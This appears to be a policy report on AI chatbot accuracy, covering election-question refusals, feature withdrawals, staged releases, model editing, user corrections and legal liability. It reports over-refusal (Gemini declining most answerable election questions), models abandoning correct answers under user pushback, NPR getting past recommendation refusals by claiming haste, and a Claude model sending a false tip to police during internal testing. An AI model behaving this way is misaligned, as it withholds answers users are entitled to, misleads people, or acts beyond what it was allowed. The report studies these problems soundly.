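In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini chatbot would restrict its answers to election questions. During 2024 it extended the restriction to AI Overviews and other products, explaining that people depend on Google for "reliable and up-to-date information" about elections.

The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* shows the effect of the restriction. In the two weeks before the UK general election of July 2024, researchers asked Gemini, ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity 100 questions with checkable answers. Of these, 45 were about voting and procedure, 48 about claims that fact-checkers had examined, and seven about policy. Perplexity answered every question and ChatGPT-4o all but one. Gemini answered only ten and otherwise told the user to try Google Search. ChatGPT-4o was correct 78% of the time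 and Perplexity 83%.

If Gemini would have been as accurate as ChatGPT-4o, its 90 refusals prevented about 20 wrong or partly wrong answers and withheld about 70 correct ones. At Perplexity's accuracy, they prevented about 15 and withheld about 75. On these assumptions, the restriction withheld between 3.5 and 5 correct answers for each faulty one it prevented. Many users could still have found the withheld information through a search.

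The restriction also did little to limit Gemini to questions it could answer well. Two of its ten answers were wrong and another was only partly correct.

A narrower restriction, covering only questions about who holds or seeks office, might have done better. ChatGPT-4o named Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, although he had resigned that spring. Perplexity got only one name right when asked for the candidates in a Welsh constituency. The answers to such questions change often, whereas the definition of a hung parliament has stayed the same for decades. The study gives no accuracy figures by type of question, so it's unclear how many errors the narrower restriction would have stopped.

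### What the assistants did in the 2026 midterms

By the 2026 US midterm elections, the main companies had mostly switched from refusing election questions to answering them with better sources. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June that Gemini and AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google's search engine, were answering election questions, while Google's default search page still left out AI content. In September, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that Google would show official voting information in all three.

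Some restrictions remained, especially on recommending candidates. NPR tested this restriction on five chatbots by posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. The table combines NPR's results, as Bot Mutiny reports them, with the companies' published plans.

| Chatbot | Plan for questions about voting | When asked whom to vote for |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Official data, plus results from the Associated Press | Declined throughout |
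| ChatGPT | Data from the non-profit Democracy Works, plus Associated Press vote counts | Declined, then gave lists |
| Claude | A banner linking to Democracy Works' voter site | Declined, then gave lists |
| Meta AI | None published by June | Declined, then gave lists |
| Grok | None published | Declined, then gave lists |

NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. Four of the chatbots then listed candidates for the liberal and conservative voters, but not for the independent. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit such answers and didn't represent ordinary use. The test is evidence only of how firmly a restriction holds, because a list of candidates isn't a falsehood. If two or three ordinary follow-up messages can undo a restriction on recommendations, an operator can't assume a similar restriction on doubtful facts would hold.

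Refusing requests for recommendations withholds few answers, since Anthropic found such requests in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one week of September. Refusing all questions about voting would withhold far more. In the October voting study, 13.9% of answers contained errors, so a blanket refusal would have withheld about six correct answers for each faulty one. Only 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, and a blanket refusal would have withheld about sixteen other answers for each of those.

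The number of correct answers lost for each error that refusing prevents varies widely between products. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that one in three of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. On those figures, refusing every question would have withheld two correct answers per error for Claude and nine for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used the interface for software developers. The non-profit behind the study, which Gardner founded, said Claude's answers through that interface were similar to those on the website.

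Gardner argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts right "should not be in the business of providing them". Other studies disagree widely about error rates, which weakens an otherwise strong argument.

- States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* (2026) found no verifiable factual errors from ChatGPT or Google's AI in its winter round, after rates of 8.2% and 6.9% the previous autumn. But ChatGPT left out candidates in nearly 90% of its answers about races for governor.
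- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.
- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error.

The studies used different questions and defined errors differently, so an operator deciding whether its product should answer election questions would have to measure that product's error rate.

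Refusals can also fall unevenly on different groups. Gardner's organisation asked the same four questions in English and Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. In English, 14% of the responses about voting were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 32% in Spanish. The figures combine deliberate refusals with technical failures, but both leave voters without an answer.

Tests for political bias give companies another reason not to refuse. According to Bernard, OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss political topics against a model in these tests. Google still restricts answers elsewhere. In September, Jornal JÁ's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that the company had blocked Gemini's answers about candidates and the electoral calendar in Brazil. OpenAI planned to show Brazilian users live vote counts for the same election.

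### A refusal that prevented no error

On October 28, 2026, days before the midterms, Google's AI Mode did not tell American users who had won the 2020 presidential election and sent them to official records instead, although it named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024. On the same day, the Gemini app correctly told Katz (2026, *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*) that Joe Biden had won in 2020.

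Google said that AI Mode checks answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older elections against historical records. In *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, Bickerton (2026) quotes the company as saying there was "a technical gap with 2020" and with the 2022 Senate races. The 2020 election may have been too old for the first check and too recent for the second. In *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) guesses that the system declined to answer when it couldn't complete the check.

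Declining to answer when a check fails is a sensible default for questions about registration deadlines, which the model may well get wrong, but it has no benefit for facts the model reliably gets right. In this case it probably prevented no errors, and because Trump disputes the 2020 result, many people took the refusal for a political decision. Google did not explain why reporters who connected through other countries got a direct answer.

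AI Mode was naming Biden again by Wednesday evening, about 19 hours after the first screenshot. An operator could have caught the fault earlier by regularly asking the restricted system a few hundred questions with well-known answers and counting the refusals.

### Two withdrawals

An operator can switch off the faulty part of a product already in use. Apple did this in January 2025 with AI summaries of news notifications on its phones, and Google did it a year later with some AI Overviews on health.

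| | Apple's news summaries | Google's health AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A summary of BBC alerts said that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself | Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity |
| Who found it | The BBC, which complained in December 2024 | *The Guardian*, with help from health experts, on January 2, 2026 |
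| Time to withdrawal | 34 days from the complaint to the suspension in test software, and 45 days to the public update | At most nine days after publication |
| What the company removed | Summaries for all news and entertainment apps | Overviews for certain questions about liver tests |
| Whether the fault returned | The summaries returned as an option in September 2025, with a warning that they may change a headline's meaning | Differently worded questions still produced overviews when the removal became public |

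Outsiders found both faults, and neither company withdrew anything until the press had reported them. In November, an Apple summary of a *New York Times* alert falsely said that the Israeli prime minister had been arrested. Apple first responded in early January, by promising a clearer label on summaries. It suspended them ten days later, eight weeks after the November error, following further errors that included naming the winner of a darts final before the match.

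Apple removed all news summaries, which stopped every error of this kind on updated phones but also removed the accurate summaries. Readers lost little because they still had the original notifications. Phones without the update kept the faulty feature, whereas Google could remove an overview from its own servers for everyone at once.

Google's removal was quicker but much narrower. *The Guardian* found that searching for "lft reference range" (LFT is short for liver function test) still brought up an overview. Overviews on cancer and mental health that the newspaper had criticised also stayed up. Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate. Blocking one wording of a question doesn't change how the answer is produced, so the same error can reappear under another wording. Blocking all questions about blood tests would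 have prevented that, but it would also have removed correct answers.

Neither company published an error rate for its feature before or after withdrawing it, so outside observers cannot tell how many errors the withdrawals prevented, or whether Apple's summaries had improved by the time they returned. Delay in withdrawing a feature still matters, because a fault that produces 100 wrong answers a day will have produced 900 after nine days and 4,500 after 45.

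### The Utah prescribing pilot

An operator can limit the harm from undiscovered faults by first deploying a system on a small scale. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The software evaluates a patient's symptoms and chooses a medicine, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

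Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review by doctors.

| Patients | Doctor's part | When the doctor can find an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | After the patient gets it |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | After the patient gets it, if the case is in the sample |

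The pilot also uses the other two controls. The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a wrong choice. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The fixed end date is a useful safeguard because the service ends unless someone decides to continue it, whereas Apple and Google had to decide to stop.

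### What 100 error-free cases prove

Suppose the doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

A system with a 5% error rate would be very unlikely to handle 100 cases without an error, but one with a 1% error rate would do so more than a third of the time. Statisticians usually report the highest error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing the result. For *n* cases without an error, this rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05, where *p* is the error rate, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A perfect record over 100 cases therefore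 shows only that the error rate is probably below about 3%. Over 500 cases, the limit falls to 0.6%.

At a 3% error rate, about 12 of the 400 patients in the second stage would receive a wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it. That may be acceptable for acne creams. For a medicine that could kill someone, an operator might want to show that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 10,000, which would take 30,000 cases without a serious error.

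The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If doctors in a pilot caught only a third of the errors, as the doctors who used CORA did, 100 cases with no reported errors would show only that the error rate is probably below 9%. For a better test, some of the doctors could choose a treatment before seeing the software's choice, and the operator could then compare the two.

Later users may also differ from the first ones. Early patients in a pilot may have milder or more typical acne, so the system could do worse as more people join. Weekly samples can detect this only if the change or the samples are large. A sample of 20 cases would have an 88% chance of including at least one error if the error rate rose to 10%, but only a 33% chance if it rose to 2%.

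### Rules for widening and reversing a release

The reported stages in Utah are defined by numbers of patients. The first stage would end after 100 patients whether the doctors had rejected none of the prescriptions or ten, unless the company or the state stepped in. A stronger rule would set the highest acceptable error rate in advance and require enough evidence that the system's error rate was below that limit. To show with the same confidence that an error rate is below 1%, an operator needs the following numbers of cases.

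| Errors found | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The operator has to choose one row before starting the trial. An operator that planned for 300 cases but extended the trial after each error would give a system with an error rate above 1% several chances to pass.

Operators also need a rule for when to reverse a release. Suppose the hypothetical service introduces a new version that gets 10% of answers wrong instead of 5%. It would add 50,000 errors a day if released to everyone, but only 500 if released to 1% of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the operator would need to grade about 430 answers from each version, which would take about 145 hours in total at ten minutes per answer. If grading took two days, the staged release would add 1,000 errors instead of 100,000. The operator could also set a lower threshold for serious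 harm, such as stopping the release after a single answer that recommends a dangerous drug dose.

Starting with 1% of users doesn't help much in catching rare faults. In a system that gives a million answers a day at full scale, a fault that appears once in every 100,000 answers would produce ten errors a day, but only one every ten days in the first stage.

Companies seldom publish rules of this kind for factual errors. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) and Google's midterm policy name their data partners, but neither gives an error rate at which the chatbot would stop answering voting questions. Apple did not publish an accuracy target for bringing back its news summaries. Companies probably avoid setting such limits partly because outsiders could check whether they had kept to a published one.

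### Errors avoided and answers withheld

If 2% of the hypothetical service's questions were about voting and it answered 13.9% of those wrongly, refusing all voting questions would prevent about 2,800 of its 50,000 daily errors but also withhold about 17,200 correct answers. The refusals are worthwhile only if an error does more than six times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is plausible for a question about a registration deadline but not for one about the name of a past president.

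A topic filter takes few resources to run. Staging takes more work because reviewers have to grade answers at each step, and it delays any improvement for most users. Staging prevents no errors if the new version is as good as the old one, but could prevent tens of thousands a day if the new version is much worse.

There is good evidence that a broad refusal stops a chatbot from answering most questions on a topic and withholds several correct answers for each error it avoids. The evidence on withdrawals is weak because it consists of individual cases without error rates. The argument that staging helps is mainly arithmetic, and the Utah pilot is too new to have shown how often its software is wrong.

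## Correcting the system and the people it misled

Withdrawing a feature stops its errors but also removes its correct answers. An operator that knows about a wrong answer can often fix it and leave the rest of the service running, but the fix only helps people who ask afterwards. If the system has already given a voter the wrong registration deadline, someone still has to give that voter the correct one.

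### Four ways to repair a wrong answer

The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Repair | What changes | Typical delay | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source | The web page or document that the model reads | Minutes to days | The model doesn't search, or finds another page with the old claim |
| Block the answer by hand | A rule that runs before or after the model | Minutes to hours | A reworded question gets past the rule |
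| Retrain on reported errors | Many of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Weeks to months | Some errors survive, and new ones appear |
| Edit a stored fact | A small part of the model's weights | Minutes, plus testing | Related answers still reflect the old fact |

Correcting the source is the simplest repair for a system that searches, because the model reads the source again for each question. An operator with its own document collection can do this in minutes. On the open web, the page's owner has to make the change, or somebody else has to publish a better page and wait for search engines to find it.

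A manual block compares each question or draft answer with a list and, if there is a match, withholds the answer or substitutes a prepared one, such as a link to the election office. Google's removal of some overviews on liver tests, described in the previous section, failed when users worded the question differently. A broader rule would catch more wordings but also more harmless questions. For example, a rule against every question containing "Michigan" and "register" would also block questions about registering a car there.

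A rule written for English may also miss the same question asked in another language, where there may be more errors to correct. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), models in the UNESCO and University College London climate study averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and 78.3% in Swahili. They therefore gave nearly twice as many wrong answers in Swahili.

### What changed after Full Fact published its corrections

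A fact-checker who publishes an article adds a correct source to the web. The Full Fact trial described in the first section, published in August 2026, also tested whether chatbots then use that source. Reporters put each question to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. The totals below count the errors that Full Fact lists for each model.

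| Model | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 7 |

Full Fact's total of 39 errors matches the number of entries in its two lists, 33 before publication and six after. The table has more errors because some entries cover several models. Of the table's seven errors after publication, six repeated earlier ones and one was new, Grok's claim that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. By the table's count, 54 of the 60 original errors, or 90%, had disappeared.

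The fact checks clearly caused some of these improvements. Grok and one Gemini model cited the fact checks when correcting their answers about a fake picture of burning ambulances and an invented confrontation in Parliament. But 90% probably overstates the effect, because models can give different answers to the same question. If a model is wrong half the time on a question, half of its errors will disappear on a second attempt without any fact check. Other news outlets may also have debunked the same claims in the meantime. Full Fact could measure the random variation by asking each question twice before publication.

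If an error is missing from the second list, the model may have given a vague answer rather than a correct one. The table also doesn't give error rates, because the number of questions is unknown.

Publishing a correction does not always stop AI systems from repeating an error. After Full Fact published its correction, two Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Either the systems did not find the article, or the models did not use it.

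Some errors are also hard for a fact-checker to anticipate. When one Gemini model was asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, it correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then added a false claim that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, with links to fake news articles. A fact-check about Prince William wouldn't necessarily correct a claim about the king.

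### Editing a fact inside the model

Correcting a web page has no effect when the model answers from memory. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change a single stored fact without retraining the whole model. One of the best known is rank-one model editing, or ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

Suppose a model has stored 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. ROME treats one layer of the model as a kind of lookup table. The layer receives a key *k*, a list of numbers that represents the museum, and multiplies it by a grid of weights *W*. The result, *Wk*, contains information the model has stored about the museum.

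To find out where such facts are stored, the researchers garbled the subject's name in the input and then restored the model's internal states one at a time, to see which ones brought the original answer back. To make an edit, the software looks for a new value *v* that leads the model to answer "1986". It then replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the museum's key now produces the new value. Of all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that least affects the results for other keys. Those results still change slightly, so a long series of edits can damage answers on unrelated subjects.

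An edit may also fail to update facts that depend on the one it changed. The edited model might give 1986 as the museum's opening year but still place its 25th anniversary in 2012. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested for such "ripple effects" in 2023 and found that editing methods often left related facts unchanged. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. That is a reason for operators to supply the correct fact through retrieval or hidden instructions, especially for facts that change as often as election rules.

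Edits apply to only one set of weights. When the operator replaces the model, the new version may have learned the old error from the same training text. The old version can also stay in use. After OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in ChatGPT in May 2026, paying users could still select its predecessor for three months. An operator can guard against errors coming back by keeping a list of every question whose answer it has corrected, with several wordings of each, and testing every new version on that list.

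### Learning from user reports

Retraining can correct kinds of error that an operator could never list one by one. Users press a button to report a wrong answer, and people or software check the reports. The developer can then train the next model on the confirmed errors, test it on them, or split them between training and testing.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the test used conversations with earlier models and was the same kind as the one described in the section on measurement.

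The 37.3% improvement is reasonable evidence that the new model does better on hard cases, but weak evidence that user reports made it better. OpenAI presents the flagged conversations as a test and doesn't describe training on them. The improvement was larger, at 52.5%, on the medical, legal and financial prompts mentioned in the section on measurement. If learning from reports had been the main cause, we might expect the largest gain on the flagged conversations, although those may be harder. A developer could test whether reports help by training two copies of a model, one with the reported errors and one without.

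Like the 52.5%, this figure is a relative reduction given without a baseline error rate. Nearly two thirds of the errors would remain, even in the kind of conversation where users had already pointed them out.

OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't make clear whether the 37.3% fall is in the number of wrong claims or in their share of all claims. If it is in the number, shorter answers could account for part of it. For example, an answer with 20% fewer claims and a 22% lower error rate per claim would contain about 37% fewer wrong claims. OpenAI describes the new model's answers as "tighter", but on HealthBench, a set of health questions, they were about 11% longer than its predecessor's, so shorter answers may explain little of the fall.

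Reducing the number of wrong claims doesn't necessarily make many more answers error-free. OpenAI found that the share of answers with an error fell by only 3% for the larger GPT-5.5 (see the section on measurement).

### When users correct the chatbot

A user can also object during the conversation. The objection becomes part of the model's input, so the model may change its answer, but only in that conversation. The next voter who asks the same question can still get the wrong deadline. Objecting isn't a reliable way to test an answer either, because models also abandon correct answers when users object.

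In the UNESCO and University College London study described in the first section, all 15 models abandoned correct answers at some point when researchers disputed them. The researchers began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise and finally presented fabricated evidence. Some models ended up endorsing false claims, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

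About 80% of the answers that changed did so after the first objection. If the same share of the fall in accuracy came at that point, a simple "I don't think that's right" lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 percentage points. Models therefore kept most of their correct answers after the first objection, rather than reversing 80% of them.

Even so, routinely challenging a chatbot would do more harm than good. Suppose users of the hypothetical service disputed every answer, and the chatbot abandoned a quarter of its correct ones. Users would lose 237,500 correct answers a day and repair at most 50,000 wrong ones. Real users object more selectively, so the result depends on how much they already know. The model's agreement adds little for a user who already knows the right date, and a user with only a hunch can't tell whether the new answer is better.

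University of Arizona researchers tested seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so the last answer a user saw depended on when the conversation ended.

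DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest model to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence that users could change its position.

Four of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. This alone doesn't show that second chances help. On questions with only two possible answers, a model that always reversed itself would also correct every error, and it would change every correct answer to a wrong one. To show that second chances help, a study has to report how often models change both right and wrong answers to the same questions, but the university's account gives only the figure for errors.

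Models can respond better when they can check who is right. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks whether an algebra solution looks okay. GPT-5.5 Instant starts by calling it correct, but then puts the result back into the original equation, finds that it doesn't work, and identifies the user's mistake. A model can't check a registration deadline this way, but an operator could make the system search again whenever a user objects and change the answer only if a reliable source supports the change.

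### Whether a correction changes what people believe

Once the system is fixed, the people it misled may still hold the false belief. The best evidence on correcting such beliefs comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against it.

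In three of the four experiments, the researchers also told the model that it could invent evidence, so the falsehoods were deliberate and the experiments don't show how often accidental errors mislead people. They are still useful here because the researchers corrected the participants afterwards. Participants who had heard arguments for the theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. A new copy of GPT-4o then received the full transcript and rebutted each false claim in a second conversation.

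The table shows the average change in belief, in points from each group's starting level.

| Experiment | After arguments for the theory | The same people after correction | People who heard only arguments against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

In both experiments, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. One participant was unsure whether the government used aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the misleading conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. The fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories and lowered belief by 14 points. Corrections again reversed the misleading effect.

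In the last column, people who were misled and then corrected ended up 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe the theory than people who had heard only arguments against it. The comparison isn't exact, because the correcting model had different instructions, but it suggests that the false arguments may have still had some effect after the correction.

Misinformation can keep influencing people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, published in 1994, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire. They did so less often when the correction supplied another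 cause, such as arson.

These results are compatible with those of Costello and colleagues. A person can rate a theory as false when asked directly and still rely on parts of it when reasoning about something else, and the belief ratings wouldn't detect that reliance. The corrections in the newer experiments could also supply an alternative explanation. For instance, the person worried about aircraft trails learned that the trails were condensation.

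Costello and colleagues also corrected people within minutes and had a full record of what the model had told them, whereas a chatbot company might not discover an error for weeks. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, published in *Science* in 2024, conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This suggests that the effect of a good correction can last, but it doesn't show whether a late correction works as well as an immediate one.

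A company can't rely on misled users to report the problem. Before the correction, participants who had heard arguments for the theory rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative than participants who had heard arguments against it did. Their trust in AI also rose more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37 for the other group. People who find a false answer convincing have no reason to flag it, so user reports will mostly cover errors that were easy to notice.

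A useful correction has to give the right overall answer as well as identify the false claims, because an answer can mislead even when most of its claims are true. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Only 5.9% of its supporting claims were clearly false, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points, partly because the model could select true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. A chatbot can also mislead by omission without being told to, for example by leaving candidates out of an answer about an election.

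### Telling people that an earlier answer was wrong

No large chatbot provider appears to routinely notify users when an earlier answer turns out to be wrong. OpenAI, for instance, has described its tests on flagged conversations without mentioning any contact with the people who reported the errors or others who received the same answer. Carmakers write to owners about dangerous faults, and newspapers print corrections. A chatbot company is in some ways better placed than a newspaper to reach the people it misled, because it often has a record of who received which answer.

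To correct the wrong registration deadline, staff could confirm the error and then search stored conversations for answers that gave that date for that district. If 200 people a day had received it for ten days, the company would need to place 2,000 notices in the affected conversations. Each notice could include the wrong date, the right date and a link to the election office.

Notices based only on an automatic detector would be much less useful. If an operator sent a notice for every flag from the detector in the section on automatic checks, the notices would cast doubt on more than two correct answers for each wrong one. An operator should therefore notify people only about confirmed errors, starting with those that could cause serious harm.

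Even then, the company could not reach everyone. Some people may have used the service without an account or deleted the conversation, and those who read an AI summary above search results may have no conversation to return to. Others may have heard the wrong date from a friend. Searching stored conversations also raises privacy concerns. A company may also be reluctant to send notices because each one is a written admission that it gave a particular person false information.

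The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests that notifying the original users might reach many of those affected, because participants seemed more cautious about sharing the claims than about believing them. After a misleading conversation with Claude or Grok, belief in the theory rose strongly, while the share of participants who said they would post in support of it rose by about nine percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. However, these were practice posts about conspiracy theories, and people may pass on a registration deadline much more readily.

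An uncorrected error in an old conversation might also return even after OpenAI has repaired the model, because GPT-5.5 Instant can draw on past chats to personalise its replies. OpenAI now shows users which saved memories and past chats shaped a personalised reply, though not always all of them, and lets users delete or correct outdated ones. This helps only if the user knows that the information is wrong. The right to have personal data corrected, which the next section covers, mainly protects the people an answer is about, not those who read it.

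### A false police tip and what incident databases record

Disclosure can be slow even when an AI system has misled only one organisation. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did little damage, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026, and other press reports).

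Anthropic published an account of this type of incident on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The model had sent the false statement itself during the company's own testing or internal use, so no outside user was involved who could have noticed and reported it.

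This should have been one of the easier cases to correct, because the tip had a single recipient with a known address. Anthropic may have taken most of the two months to find the tip, which would call for better monitoring, or it may have found the tip early and been slow to tell the police, which would call for a deadline for notifying those affected. Companies could help outsiders judge such cases by publishing the date of each error and the dates when they found it, told those affected and fixed the cause.

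Public databases collect some incidents that companies don't disclose. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but it relies largely on published accounts. One entry reproduces *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), which describes a problem that the campaign group Global Witness looked for and found in its own tests. The entry doesn't identify any member of the public who was misled.

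The entry is numbered 6781, and the hypothetical service would make that many errors in a little over three hours. Incident databases help show what kinds of harm occur and whether a fault has happened before. They can't show how common an error is, because they mostly leave out errors that nobody noticed or thought worth writing about. They also don't notify the people who received the wrong answers.

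### Errors repaired and people reached

Correcting sources might repair about 90% of the errors it targets, judging by Full Fact's lists, but somebody has to find and research each error first. If people published corrections for 1% of the hypothetical service's 50,000 daily errors, about 450 errors a day would disappear. This doesn't directly remove any correct answers, but each correction takes up a journalist's or page owner's time. Manual blocks are faster and cheaper, but they also withhold correct answers to similar questions.

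Model updates remove many more errors. At the rates OpenAI reported, an update that reduced the number of answers with an error by 3% would remove 1,500 errors a day. A 37.3% reduction in wrong claims would remove about 18,700 a day if it carried over to whole answers. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without user reports, and new errors may offset part of it.

There is good evidence that a published correction can change a chatbot's answer, though the 90% figure is uncertain because Full Fact had no comparison group. Several experiments with hundreds of people each provide strong evidence that an immediate, detailed correction lowers false belief. It is unknown whether a brief notice weeks later would help, and no provider has published a test of one.

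## Legal responsibility for false answers

A company has little financial reason to find and correct wrong answers if other people bear the loss. Legal liability can shift some of that loss to the company, and a court can order it to stop repeating a false statement.

### When liability gives a reason to check

Suppose a check costs *C* dollars a day and stops *n* errors, each of which would have caused *H* dollars of harm on average. Leaving aside any correct answers it blocks, the check is worthwhile for society if

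*nH* > *C*.

If the company has to pay for only a share *q* of the harm, the check saves it money only if

*nqH* > *C*.

For the hypothetical service, searching the web to check every answer would cost about $11,000 a day. If this stopped 20,000 errors a day that would each have done $2 of harm, it would prevent $40,000 of harm a day. A company that paid for 1% of the harm would save $400 a day and have no financial reason to run the check. The company would break even at 27.5%.

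The share *q* depends on the kind of error. It is highest when a false answer names a person or business, because the victim is identifiable and may have a provable loss. Even then, the victim has to find out about an answer that only other people may have seen. For a voter given the wrong registration deadline, *q* is close to zero, since a lost vote has no monetary value and the voter may never learn why the registration failed. If a wrong answer costs 10,000 people $3 each, the total loss is $30,000, but none of them would sue alone over $3. Some errors give nobody a claim, such as the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum.

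### The Munich injunction

The best-documented ruling on AI search summaries concerns false claims about a Munich publisher and a subsidiary. Google's autocomplete suggested the word *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam") to people who typed the name of the publisher's online shop. In January 2026, a search for the shop's name with that word produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, linked it and the subsidiary to unrelated companies, and accused them of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. It also listed signs of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do. A search six days later produced similar claims. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

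The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyer used its online form. A search on February 10 still produced much the same claims, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted a preliminary injunction in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026). Google had relied on earlier rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine has to act on other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice gave search engines this protection because people could not make sense of the internet without them, and because a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it can't easily investigate them.

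The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Ordinary links already make the internet usable, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges treated the overviews as Google's own statements because Google alone controlled the software, which had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies, so the publishers could not have sued the pages' authors over the claimed connection. Protecting Google would have left the publishers without an effective remedy.

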